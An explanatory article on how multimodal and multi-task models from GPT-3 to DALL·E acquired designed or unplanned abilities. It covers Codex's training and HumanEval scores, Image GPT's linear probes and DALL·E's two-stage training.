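# Designed and unplanned abilities in multimodal AI models up to Gato

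## What multimodal and multi-task models are, and what "designed" and "emergent" mean

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, sound or robot movements. A multi-task model is one neural network that performs many tasks. A model can be one without being the other. A program that only captions photographs is multimodal but has one task, while a program that translates, summarises and answers questions in writing is multi-task but has one modality.

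Between 2020 and 2022, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published several large models that were multimodal, multi-task or both. OpenAI published GPT-3, which writes text; Codex, which writes computer code; Image GPT and DALL·E, which make pictures; and CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions. DeepMind's Gato, published in May 2022, plays video games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. The developers had trained these models for some of their abilities, but people discovered others only by experimenting with the finished models. Mixed modalities have since become so common that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "large language model" to models that also process images and tool commands.

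### Turning everything into one sequence

All of these models except CLIP work by guessing the next token in a sequence. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and each token has a number in a fixed list. Computer code is already text, so it needs no special handling.

Images and movements take more preparation. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) cut each image for Gato into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave each button press in a video game a number. They scaled continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins. When the network predicts a bin, the program converts it back into a torque and applies it to the joint. Roboticists were still refining this step in 2026. *OAT* (2026), which also turns continuous movement into tokens, requires that every possible token sequence decode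 into a valid movement.

The tokens go into a transformer, a network design that relates every token to the others in its input. The transformer outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its weights, the numbers inside the network, determine how it turns input into output. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

A toy picture shows the procedure. It has four square patches, two red ones on top and two blue ones below. Suppose a list of eight possible patches, in which number 3 is plain red and number 5 is plain blue. With the caption "red above blue" in front, and the patches in reading order, the example becomes a sequence of seven tokens:

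red · above · blue · 3 · 3 · 5 · 5

The network receives the three words and assigns a probability to each of the eight patches that could come fourth. Before training, it has learned nothing that favors any patch, so each gets about 1/8. The correct patch is number 3, so the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make 3 more probable after those words. It does the same for the remaining places.

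This process reduces the loss, which measures the network's error. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. If the network gives each correct patch a probability of 1/8, the loss is about 2.08 per patch, or 8.32 for the four-patch picture. If training on many captioned pictures raises the probabilities of the correct patches to 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the total falls to about 0.54.

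No one has defined "above" for the network. If "blue above red" is just as common in the training data, a network that ignored word order could do no better than even odds on the first patch. A probability of 0.8 there means the network has learned to use word order. To make a new picture, a user types a caption and the program picks patches one at a time, feeding each back in before it picks the next. DALL·E, described in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), uses this layout at full size, with up to 256 caption tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens.

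The general formula is short:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_L$ are the tokens, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $m_l$ is a multiplier that the developers choose for each token. The multiplier is one of the few parts of the mathematics that show what the developers wanted the model to do. In the toy example it is 1 for patches and 0 for words. Reed and colleagues set it to 1 for text and actions and to 0 for everything else, including images, which is why Gato can take images as input but cannot generate them. Ramesh and colleagues cared mostly about images, so they gave the image's part of the loss seven times the weight of the caption's.

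### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompts

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, and it uses very broad data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, pretrained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The usual next step at the time was fine-tuning, which is further training on typically thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples of one task. Fine-tuning works well, but someone has to collect new examples for each task.

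Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on new tasks without changing its weights, by putting each task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In few-shot use, it also contains worked examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can take in at once, which is usually 10 to 100. In both cases, the model predicts what comes next, as it does with any other text.

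The wording and layout of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model performs. The LAMBADA test, for example, asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2 percent right with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 86.4 percent with several examples laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises (few-shot). "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" attributes the lower zero-shot score to the bare passage, which doesn't signal that exactly one word is missing, so the model also puts probability on longer continuations. With a single example, GPT-3's score fell to 72.5 percent, and the few-shot layout cut the accuracy of the smallest model in the paper by almost 20 percent while it helped the largest. A poor score may therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the prompt was poor. Getting a trained model to show what it can do is called elicitation.

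### One architecture or one set of weights

"One model for everything" can mean one architecture used for many tasks or one set of weights that performs them all. An architecture is a plan for a network, and a set of weights is the result of training a network built to that plan. Ten teams can train the same transformer design on ten kinds of data and end up with ten models that can't perform each other's tasks. Brown and colleagues describe roughly this situation before GPT-3, when the architecture had become general but each task still needed its own fine-tuning. GPT-3 used one set of weights for dozens of language tasks, and Gato used one to play games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm.

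The distinction clears up a common confusion about GPT-3 and images. GPT-3 took in and produced only text. It was trained on a filtered crawl of the web, a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia, and Brown and colleagues named images as something future models might add. "GPT-3's image abilities" can therefore mean several things, only one of which is an ability of GPT-3 on its own. That ability is working with text that stands in for a picture, such as a written description or drawing commands that other software turns into an image. The phrase may also refer to Image GPT or DALL·E, which share GPT-3's general design but have different weights and were trained on pictures. It may refer to a combined system, in which an added component converts pictures into input that a text-trained network can use. Some people mean later models with "GPT"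 in the name that accept images directly.

### Designed, unplanned and emergent

An ability is designed if the developers chose the data, architecture or training objective to produce it. It is unplanned if someone finds it in a trained model and the developers made none of these choices to produce it.

In its most common technical sense, "emergent" describes an ability that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. A standard example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. According to figures repeated in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of the sums right, one with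 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full GPT-3 got 80 percent. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2022 definition as the first one specific to language models and the most used, and *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, puts the 2022 paper's citations above 5,500.

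Whether an ability was planned and whether it is emergent are separate questions. Suppose a company trains four captioning models of increasing size on holiday photographs, and a customer notices that the models can tell the time from clock faces. The company never thought about clocks, so the ability is unplanned. But when its engineers test the models, the scores are 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The ability is not emergent, because the engineers could have predicted the fourth score from the first three.

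Suppose a laboratory wants a model to multiply three-digit numbers. Its engineers fill the training data with worked multiplications and train four models, each ten times the size of the last. The three smaller models get almost nothing right, and the largest gets 75 percent right. This ability is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, but the laboratory also designed the training to produce it.

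Their survey describes a real case similar to this one. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions is meant to make models follow instructions they have not seen before, so the resulting ability is planned. In one study, it made models with 8 billion weights or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the behaviour from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that the size at which an ability appears depends on the data and the training, and is not a fixed property of the ability.

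Many authors use "emergent" more loosely, as Wei and colleagues note. Krakauer and colleagues find papers that apply it to anything a model was not explicitly trained to do, from analogies to legal reasoning. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, include emergent properties among five common claims about language models that researchers mention much more often than the claims' many caveats. When Ramesh and colleagues write of image-to-image translation "emerging" in DALL·E, they are contrasting it with earlier systems that needed custom methods for the task, so their remark is about design.

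People understandably came to call any surprise in a trained network emergent, because the word already suggested something unplanned. In physics, emergence usually means that many simple parts together show a property that nobody put there on purpose and that can be described in a new, simpler way. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of quartz, whose piezoelectricity (it produces a voltage under pressure) was never a target of design or learning. Engineers rarely call their own products emergent, because the products do what someone built them to do. Krakauer and colleagues would drop the word from most of its uses for trained networks and keep it for cases where researchers can show that a network has formed new, compressed internal representations along with the skill. That standard is reasonable for complexity science but too demanding for sorting the abilities of models from 2020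 to 2022, since no one has looked inside most of them for such representations. It is more practical to ask what happened outside the network.

### Three questions to ask of any ability

To tell whether developers aimed at an ability, we can look at what they wrote before and during training, and at what they did with the data and the loss. Sometimes a model acquires an ability no one aimed at, even though the developers' choices worked against it. OpenAI filtered the training text of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to leave only English, but Brown and colleagues report that GPT-2 could still translate between French and English to some degree.

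A model can pick up an unplanned ability from examples in its training data that nobody knew were there. For translation, GPT-2 had at least some such examples, because about 10 megabytes of French had slipped past the filter. Even the people who own the data can find it hard to establish what examples it contains. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of the overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much. They later found 132 Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) in the data, in a different format from the test. They also say they cannot tell in general whether few-shot prompting teaches GPT-3 a new task or helps it recognise one it learned in training. They argue that translation must come from the training text, while unscrambling the letters of a word looks more like something picked up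 from the prompt.

Showing that someone forecast an ability requires a dated prediction, and people are quick to assume that none exists. For example, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a large group of Stanford researchers, describes GPT-3's in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated". The first claim is fair, since the training loss rewards only good predictions of the next token. The second is doubtful. OpenAI's own researchers had already tried in-context learning on GPT-2, with weak results, and Brown and colleagues write that they trained GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that it would improve strongly with size, which it did.

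## How GPT-3's programming ability was found and then trained into Codex

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it wanted a general language model that could, for instance, write articles, correct grammar and translate. Greg Brockman, one of its co-founders, said in 2021 that the company had no intention at that stage of teaching the model to help with code. By the end of June 2021, OpenAI had trained Codex, a relative of GPT-3, specifically to program. GitHub, the site where programmers store and share source code, had built Codex into an assistant called Copilot. OpenAI gave both kinds of model the same test, so we can compare GPT-3's unplanned programming ability with what Codex gained from deliberate training.

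### Python inside the company, web pages outside

OpenAI's staff noticed early on that GPT-3 could write simple programs from Python docstrings, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recall in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex. Python is a programming language, and a docstring is a plain-English description that a programmer puts at the top of a function (a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result). Even these simple programs excited the researchers, because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code.

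OpenAI acted on the discovery quickly. It collected the training data for Codex in May 2020, the same month Brown and colleagues published GPT-3. That month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also demonstrated a model at Microsoft's Build conference that wrote code from English instructions. A VentureBeat column (2020) called the demonstration incredible, though not terribly practical. Datamation's account of the talk listed code-writing among the "initially unexpected" things the model could do. WIRED later described the model as a language model fine-tuned on code from GitHub, so it was not plain GPT-3, and OpenAI was already training for programming before it opened GPT-3 to outside users.

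Those users got access from June 2020 through an API, which let their own software send prompts to the model. According to a summary in AIhub, they could choose among four sizes of model but could not fine-tune any, so GPT-3's output came from its existing weights and their prompts. In July, a developer, Sharif Shameem, posted a layout generator on Twitter. A user described a web page in English, and GPT-3 wrote it in JSX, a form of JavaScript for building web pages. From a description of Google's home page, it produced code that a browser displayed as a nearly perfect copy.

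Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, later said at a conference that OpenAI found unanticipated abilities in GPT-3 while training it, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. He said OpenAI learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, *Washington Post*, 17 February 2023). He said a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of the things a model can do, and he worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

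The remarks are a recollection from more than two years later, mostly paraphrased by the reporters, but they fit the other evidence. Chen and colleagues describe the same early finding about Python, although Amodei is one of the co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation. The report does not identify the tweet, but it sounds like Shameem's or one of the others from that July.

### How code got into GPT-3's text

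GPT-3 could learn to program because people write about programming on the web. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Pile* that OpenAI had not explicitly gathered any code for it. But most of its training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of all kinds of web pages. Software that extracts text from a web page removes the layout markup but keeps the code displayed to readers.

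A tutorial, for example, might contain the sentence "To turn a list around, use the reverse command" followed by the line `numbers.reverse()`. To predict that line well, a network has to connect an English description with working code, and a docstring prompt requires the same connection. GPT-3 could also write such tutorials. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, mentions JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked among GPT-3's samples, and adds that the standard language benchmarks gave no reason to expect them.

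Gao and colleagues at EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an experiment that shows how much a network can learn about code from an ordinary web crawl. They trained three networks of the same design, with 1.3 billion weights each, each on a different collection of text cut to the same size, about 40 GB. Then they measured how well each network predicted unseen code from GitHub, using bits per byte, a rescaled version of the loss. Lower scores are better. A byte is roughly one character, and a network that typically gives the correct next character a probability of one half scores 1.

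The network trained on an unfiltered English crawl scored 0.93 on GitHub code, where lower is better. A second network, trained on CC-100, a crawl filtered to remove text that was too unlike Wikipedia or too similar to it, scored 1.65. A third, trained on the Pile, the group's own mixture of 22 sources including GitHub, scored 0.56. These scores mean that the networks typically gave the correct character a probability of about 52, 32 and 68 percent, respectively. An unfiltered crawl therefore contains a good deal of code that nobody deliberately included, and a filter meant to improve the prose can remove much of it. OpenAI also filtered GPT-3's crawl, but by a different method, so we can't infer from this experiment how much code GPT-3 was trained on.

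Gao and colleagues also tested the finished GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on the same kind of code. The four GPT-3 models on the API scored 0.88, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.56, from smallest to largest. The GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a narrower set of web pages, scored between 1.3 and 1.8, and the bigger ones were not consistently better. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and Gao and colleagues assume that the smallest of the four GPT-3 models had 2.7 billion. The difference in size is modest, so GPT-3's broader web text probably accounts for most of the improvement between the two.

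### Training Codex for the job

For Codex, Chen and colleagues started with 54 million public software projects on GitHub, which contained 179 GB of distinct Python files. They removed files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines, or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. They then took GPT models of up to 12 billion weights, pretrained on text, and fine-tuned them on 100 billion tokens of code.

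The researchers fine-tuned Codex on a third as many tokens as GPT-3's pretraining had used. For the 12-billion-weight model, fine-tuning took about as much computing power as pretraining. Python programmers indent lines to show which commands belong together, but GPT-3's token list, made for prose, encoded runs of spaces inefficiently. The researchers added tokens for runs of different lengths, which let Codex represent code with about 30 percent fewer tokens.

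Chen and colleagues then trained a second version, Codex-S, on a narrower set of data, because files on GitHub contain a lot besides functions, such as settings and stored data. They collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-practice sites, and created about 40,000 more by recording the inputs and outputs of functions in open-source projects while the projects' own tests ran. They had Codex try each problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved, because the description might be ambiguous or the task too hard. In the loss formula, they set the multiplier to 0 for the tokens of the problem and 1 for those of the solution.

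### HumanEval and pass@k

The researchers needed a test whose answers were not already in the training data. More than ten public projects on GitHub, for example, contain solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. So they wrote 164 new problems by hand and called the collection HumanEval. Some resemble simple programming interview questions. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, and the model has to write the function's body.

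One of the easiest HumanEval problems is to write a function that returns a list with every element increased by 1. Testing software runs the model's function on several inputs and checks the results. For example, the input [1, 2, 3] must give [2, 3, 4]. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 of these checks, called unit tests, per problem, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes them all. Many earlier evaluations had compared a program's wording with that of a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

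A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it, they generate a larger number of attempts, $n$, for each problem (200 in their tests), count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

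$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all problems. The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ wrong ones.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two are correct. Of the 10 possible pairs of attempts, 3 contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the model gets all five attempts wrong on another problem, pass@2 for that problem is 0, and the average for the two problems is 0.35. A simpler method would use the success rate of 2/5 to calculate 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64 for the first problem, but Chen and colleagues show that this method gives biased estimates.

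The number of attempts matters a great deal on hard problems. One published example asks for a function that undoes a scrambling of letters. Codex had only a 0.005 chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1), which corresponds to one correct answer in 200. Its pass@100 on that problem is 0.5, because a random 100 of those 200 attempts have an even chance of including the correct one.

### The scores

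With one attempt per problem, a GPT model of 12 billion weights solved none of the 164 problems. GPT-J, a general language model of 6 billion weights trained on the Pile, solved 11.4 percent. The largest Codex solved 28.8 percent, and Codex-S solved 37.7 percent. Given 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one correct program for 77.5 percent of them.

The last figure assumes that someone can use the unit tests to find the correct program. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt that Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5 percent. This is closer to what a programmer would get from an assistant that offers a single suggestion.

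The table below shows more results, including those for GPT-Neo, an older set of general models trained on the Pile. The figures come from Chen and colleagues' detailed results, which sometimes differ slightly from their headline figures (11.6 percent for GPT-J, for example).

| Model | Weights | Code in its training data | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | similar to GPT-Neo | none gathered on purpose | near 0% | near 0% |
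| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | about 8% from GitHub | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 8% from GitHub | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 159 GB of Python, after text | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 159 GB of Python, after text | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 159 GB of Python, after text | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | as Codex, plus single functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

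Codex was still weak at programming. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex, despite having read far less code. They also tested Codex on docstrings built from simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then deleting every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps in a row can usually program ten.

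### Why a visible ability scored zero

Differences in model size, grading and selection help explain the score of zero, despite the web pages people made with GPT-3 in July 2020. The model that scored zero had 12 billion weights, while API users could prompt the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. Grading was also stricter, since a function that mishandles an empty list fails its unit tests, while a web page with a crooked margin still looks like a web page. People also chose which results to post. One commentator on the early demonstrations estimated a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, or about three tries for each usable piece of a page.

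Compounding errors are another reason a model can know a good deal about code but rarely finish a correct program. If a function takes 60 tokens and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 60 are right is about 0.2 percent. At 98 percent per token, it rises to about 30 percent. Real tasks are more forgiving because many different programs can be correct, but a model can still improve steadily on single tokens for a long time before its score changes noticeably. Amodei described the same pattern in arithmetic on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he also said that models sometimes learn to code very abruptly.

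The smaller GPT models could hardly write whole functions at all, at least from a bare docstring. They scored near zero even with 100 attempts per problem. If they had solved a typical problem once in 200 attempts, their pass@100 would have been around 50 percent.

A different prompt might have helped, since Codex was also sensitive to the code in its prompt. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs into the prompt, Codex wrote worse programs than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow bad code with more bad code.

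### More code or a different intention?

Codex differs from GPT-3 in both its developers' goal and its training data. GPT-J and GPT-Neo help separate these factors, because their developers wanted general language models but trained them on text that included some code. At around 2.5 billion weights, GPT solves close to 0 percent of the problems, GPT-Neo 6.4 percent and Codex 21.4 percent. All three use similar designs, so most of the difference probably comes from the data. Even the smallest Codex, with 12 million weights, solved 2 percent of the problems, while a GPT model a thousand times its size solved none. When it announced Copilot, GitHub (2021) also attributed Codex's lead over GPT-3 partly to the much higher concentration of source code in Codex's training data.

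GPT-J was meant for general use, but its programming ability was designed. It was trained on the Pile, which includes code from GitHub. Gao and colleagues had seen GPT-3 complete code without any code collection in its training data, and they added GitHub in the hope of improving on that. GitHub makes up 7.59 percent of the Pile. They also predicted that a model of GPT-3's size would do significantly better on software tasks if it were trained on the Pile.

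The comparison shows what happens when developers who all want some programming ability supply different amounts of code, though it is not a clean experiment. The GitHub part of the Pile covers many programming languages, while HumanEval tests only Python, so 8 percent overstates the share of directly useful code. But that figure also leaves out the large amount of programming advice in the Pile's text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Still, the scores follow the data closely enough that they can be explained without giving the developers' wishes any role beyond the choice of training text.

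The order of the training text matters as well as the amount. In Python files, a docstring comes before the code it describes, and Codex could write code from docstrings but was hard to get to write docstrings for existing code. Chen and colleagues had to train another version, with the order reversed, to do that. They graded its docstrings themselves and judged 20.3 percent of them correct.

Outsiders can easily mistake the effect of undisclosed training data for a surprising ability. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) found that Codex did surprisingly well in languages other than Python, the only one that Chen and colleagues had described in its training data. Xu and colleagues tested a later version through OpenAI's API and suspected that OpenAI had trained it on other languages too, but they couldn't check. The result may therefore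 not be a case of transfer, in which learning one language helps with others. They also trained a much smaller model, PolyCoder, on code in 12 languages, and it predicted C programs better than Codex did.

### What Codex kept from GPT-3

Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help Codex understand docstrings. But models that started from GPT-3's weights ended up no better than models trained from scratch, though they learned faster. The researchers suggest that the code dataset was so large that the starting weights no longer affected the final result. Code also contains plenty of English in its comments and docstrings. GPT-3's unplanned ability gave OpenAI a reason to believe that a specialised model would work, but Codex did not need GPT-3's weights to reach its final level.

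The ability grew predictably once OpenAI trained for it. On unseen Python code, the loss fell by about 26 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. HumanEval scores also rose smoothly, from 2.0 percent at 12 million weights to 8.2 percent at 85 million, 16.2 percent at 679 million and 28.8 percent at 12 billion. The smaller GPT models had all scored close to zero, so there was little reason to expect this growth from their scores alone.

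By late 2026, models write much larger pieces of software than HumanEval asked for.

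## Image GPT and DALL·E, the GPT design trained on pictures

In June 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out, OpenAI presented Image GPT, a set of networks that share GPT-2's design but predict pixels instead of words. DALL·E, which draws pictures from captions, followed in January 2021. OpenAI intended each model's main ability, but it had not expected that DALL·E could also redraw a picture in another form, for example by turning a photograph of a cat into a sketch.

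### Image GPT

Image GPT treats a picture as a line of pixels and predicts each pixel's colour from the pixels before it. Computers usually store a pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. OpenAI used a palette of 512 colours instead, so that each pixel became a single token and the line was a third as long. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels would still take 65,536 tokens, and a transformer that relates every token to the others needs a great deal of computation at that length. OpenAI therefore shrank its pictures to between 32 and 64 pixels a side.

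OpenAI deliberately built no knowledge of images into the network. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the pixel directly below another comes 32 places later in the sequence, and the network had to learn from the data that the two are neighbours. OpenAI trained three models, with 76 million to 1.4 billion weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. It trained a fourth, with 6.8 billion weights, on a mixture of ImageNet and pictures from the web.

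OpenAI mainly used a linear probe to test whether a network that had learned to continue pictures had also learned to recognise what was in them. The researchers froze the network, fed it a picture and recorded the numbers that one of its inner layers computed, averaged over all the pixels. The 1.4-billion-weight model gave 1,536 numbers per picture. They then used labelled pictures to fit a formula that scores each category by multiplying each number by a fixed factor and adding up the results. For example, if one number tends to be high for pictures with wheels and another for pictures with fur, a formula that adds the first and subtracts the second will separate trucks from cats. Such a formula works poorly on raw pixels, so if it works well on the network's numbers, the network must already compute most of what distinguishes the categories.

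Image GPT worked well on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories, the probe got 96.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for SimCLR, a method designed to learn from unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, Image GPT scored 82.8 percent and SimCLR 80.2. SimCLR did better on ImageNet's thousand categories, with 76.5 percent against 72.0 for the largest Image GPT. When OpenAI fine-tuned the whole 1.4-billion-weight network on CIFAR-10, it reached 99.0 percent, compared with 99.3 percent for a model pretrained on 300 million labelled images.

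Training the 1.4-billion-weight version of Image GPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 graphics processor, while a specialised image network with similar performance needed about 70. OpenAI presented Image GPT as a proof of concept and said that it needed too much computing for practical use.

OpenAI trained the models to find out whether they would learn to classify images, even though the training loss rewarded only good guesses about the next pixel. It had reason to expect that they would, because a network that can convincingly continue a half-finished picture of a dog must have learned something about dogs. The experiments supported this idea, since larger models and longer training improved the predictions and the probe scores together.

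OpenAI pointed out that text is full of examples of tasks, like questions followed by answers. A line of pixels does not clearly contain the name of the thing it shows, so Image GPT's features can't come from stray labelled examples in the training data. This distinguishes its classification result from GPT-3's programming, and from GPT-2's French, which may have come from stray French text.

### How DALL·E makes a picture

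DALL·E generates images of 256 by 256 pixels, which Image GPT could not have handled. Ramesh and colleagues objected to using pixels as tokens because long sequences of pixels take up too much memory, and because a network that predicts them uses much of its capacity on fine texture instead of the shapes that make an object recognisable. They avoided both problems by training in two stages.

In the first stage of DALL·E's training, an encoder and a decoder learned from pictures alone. The encoder turns a picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192. The decoder turns the grid back into a picture, and training makes this copy resemble the original. Each code covers roughly 8 by 8 pixels. A picture that took 196,608 colour values now takes 1,024 codes, so the sequence is 192 times shorter. The copies are usually easy to recognise, but they can lose details such as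 the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and decoder and trained a transformer with 12 billion weights on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each example was a single sequence made up of the caption (up to 256 tokens) followed by the picture's 1,024 codes.

A single inequality covers both stages:

$$\ln p_{\theta,\psi}(x,y) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid x)}\Big[\ln p_\theta(x\mid y,z)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(y,z\mid x),\,p_\psi(y,z)\big)\Big]$$

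Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its caption and $z$ the grid of codes. The left side is the logarithm of the probability that the whole system gives to the captioned picture. Training should make this probability high, but computing it directly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all $8192^{1024}$ possible grids. Training instead raises the right side, which cannot exceed the left when the multiplier $\beta$ is 1.

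The first term on the right is large when the decoder, $p_\theta$, rebuilds the picture accurately from its codes. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between the codes that the encoder, $q_\phi$, produces and those to which the transformer, $p_\psi$, assigns high probability. In the first stage there was no transformer, so Ramesh and colleagues treated all 8,192 codes as equally likely and adjusted only the encoder and decoder. They found that a $\beta$ of 6.6 led to more accurate copies. In the second stage they adjusted only the transformer. With the encoder fixed, the gap could shrink only if the transformer predicted captions and codes better, so this stage amounted to minimizing the ordinary next-token loss.

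To draw a new picture, the transformer reads a caption and picks 1,024 codes one after another, and the decoder turns them into pixels. For most of its published examples, OpenAI generated 512 candidates per caption and used CLIP, another of its models, to select those that best matched the caption.

### GPT-3's design with weights of its own

In its announcement post, *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI calls the model "a 12-billion parameter version of GPT-3". This almost certainly means that DALL·E shares GPT-3's design, not that OpenAI taught GPT-3 itself to draw. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Ramesh and colleagues describe training DALL·E's transformer on captioned pictures without mentioning GPT-3's weights as a starting point.

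Unlike Codex, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning text-trained GPT models, DALL·E learned what it knew about language from captions. Its ability to generate images is therefore not evidence that GPT-3 had an undiscovered ability to do so.

### Pictures from captions

OpenAI designed DALL·E to draw pictures from captions. It collected pairs of captions and pictures for this purpose, put the caption first in each sequence and gave the picture most of the weight in the loss. Ramesh and colleagues took captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and showed people DALL·E's picture next to one by DF-GAN, a leading earlier system trained on that collection. Five people judged each pair. The majority found DALL·E's picture more realistic 90.0 percent of the time and a better match for the caption 93.3 percent of the time.

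DALL·E had never trained on the MS-COCO captions, but its training data contained about 21 percent of the collection's test photographs. Excluding these made no significant difference to a separate, automatic measure of picture quality. DALL·E also benefited from the use of CLIP to select from 512 candidates, so the comparison is between whole systems. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, DALL·E did much worse than the best earlier system on the automatic measure. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that a general model has less of an advantage on such specialised pictures.

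Even DALL·E's designed ability, drawing pictures that match their captions, went further than the developers expected. Given the caption "a tapir made of accordion", DALL·E drew animals with an accordion for a body, and Ramesh and colleagues write that they had not originally anticipated this kind of generalisation. The ability was also unreliable. When the caption described a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL·E sometimes put sweaters on both animals. Nobody could have listed beforehand every caption that would work, so an odd combination like the tapir is a surprising success at the task OpenAI had chosen.

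### Redrawing a given picture

Redrawing an existing picture is a different task, called image-to-image translation. In one example, Ramesh and colleagues fixed the codes for the upper part of a picture, which showed a photograph of a cat, and asked for "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch at the bottom". The fixed codes filled 15 of the grid's 32 rows, or 480 of its 1,024 places. DALL·E filled the rest with a sketch of a similar-looking cat.

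DALL·E's ability to complete a partial image was predictable. It generates image codes in a fixed order, so a user can supply the first rows and let the model complete the rest, and OpenAI notes that the training procedure allows this. Image GPT had already completed half-finished pictures. But DALL·E could also follow an instruction about how the new part should relate to the part it was given. OpenAI wrote that it "did not anticipate that this capability would emerge" and that it had made no changes to the network or the training to encourage it.

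The same method could turn a picture upside down, make it grey, or put the cat on a greeting card, a postage stamp or a phone case. In other examples from OpenAI's *DALL·E*, the model added sunglasses or a bow tie to the animal and had to place them on the correct part of the body. Changing only the animal's colour was less reliable. When it worked, the model had separated the animal from its background, another task that computer-vision researchers usually train networks to do. Ramesh and colleagues call the whole ability rudimentary and its reliability limited.

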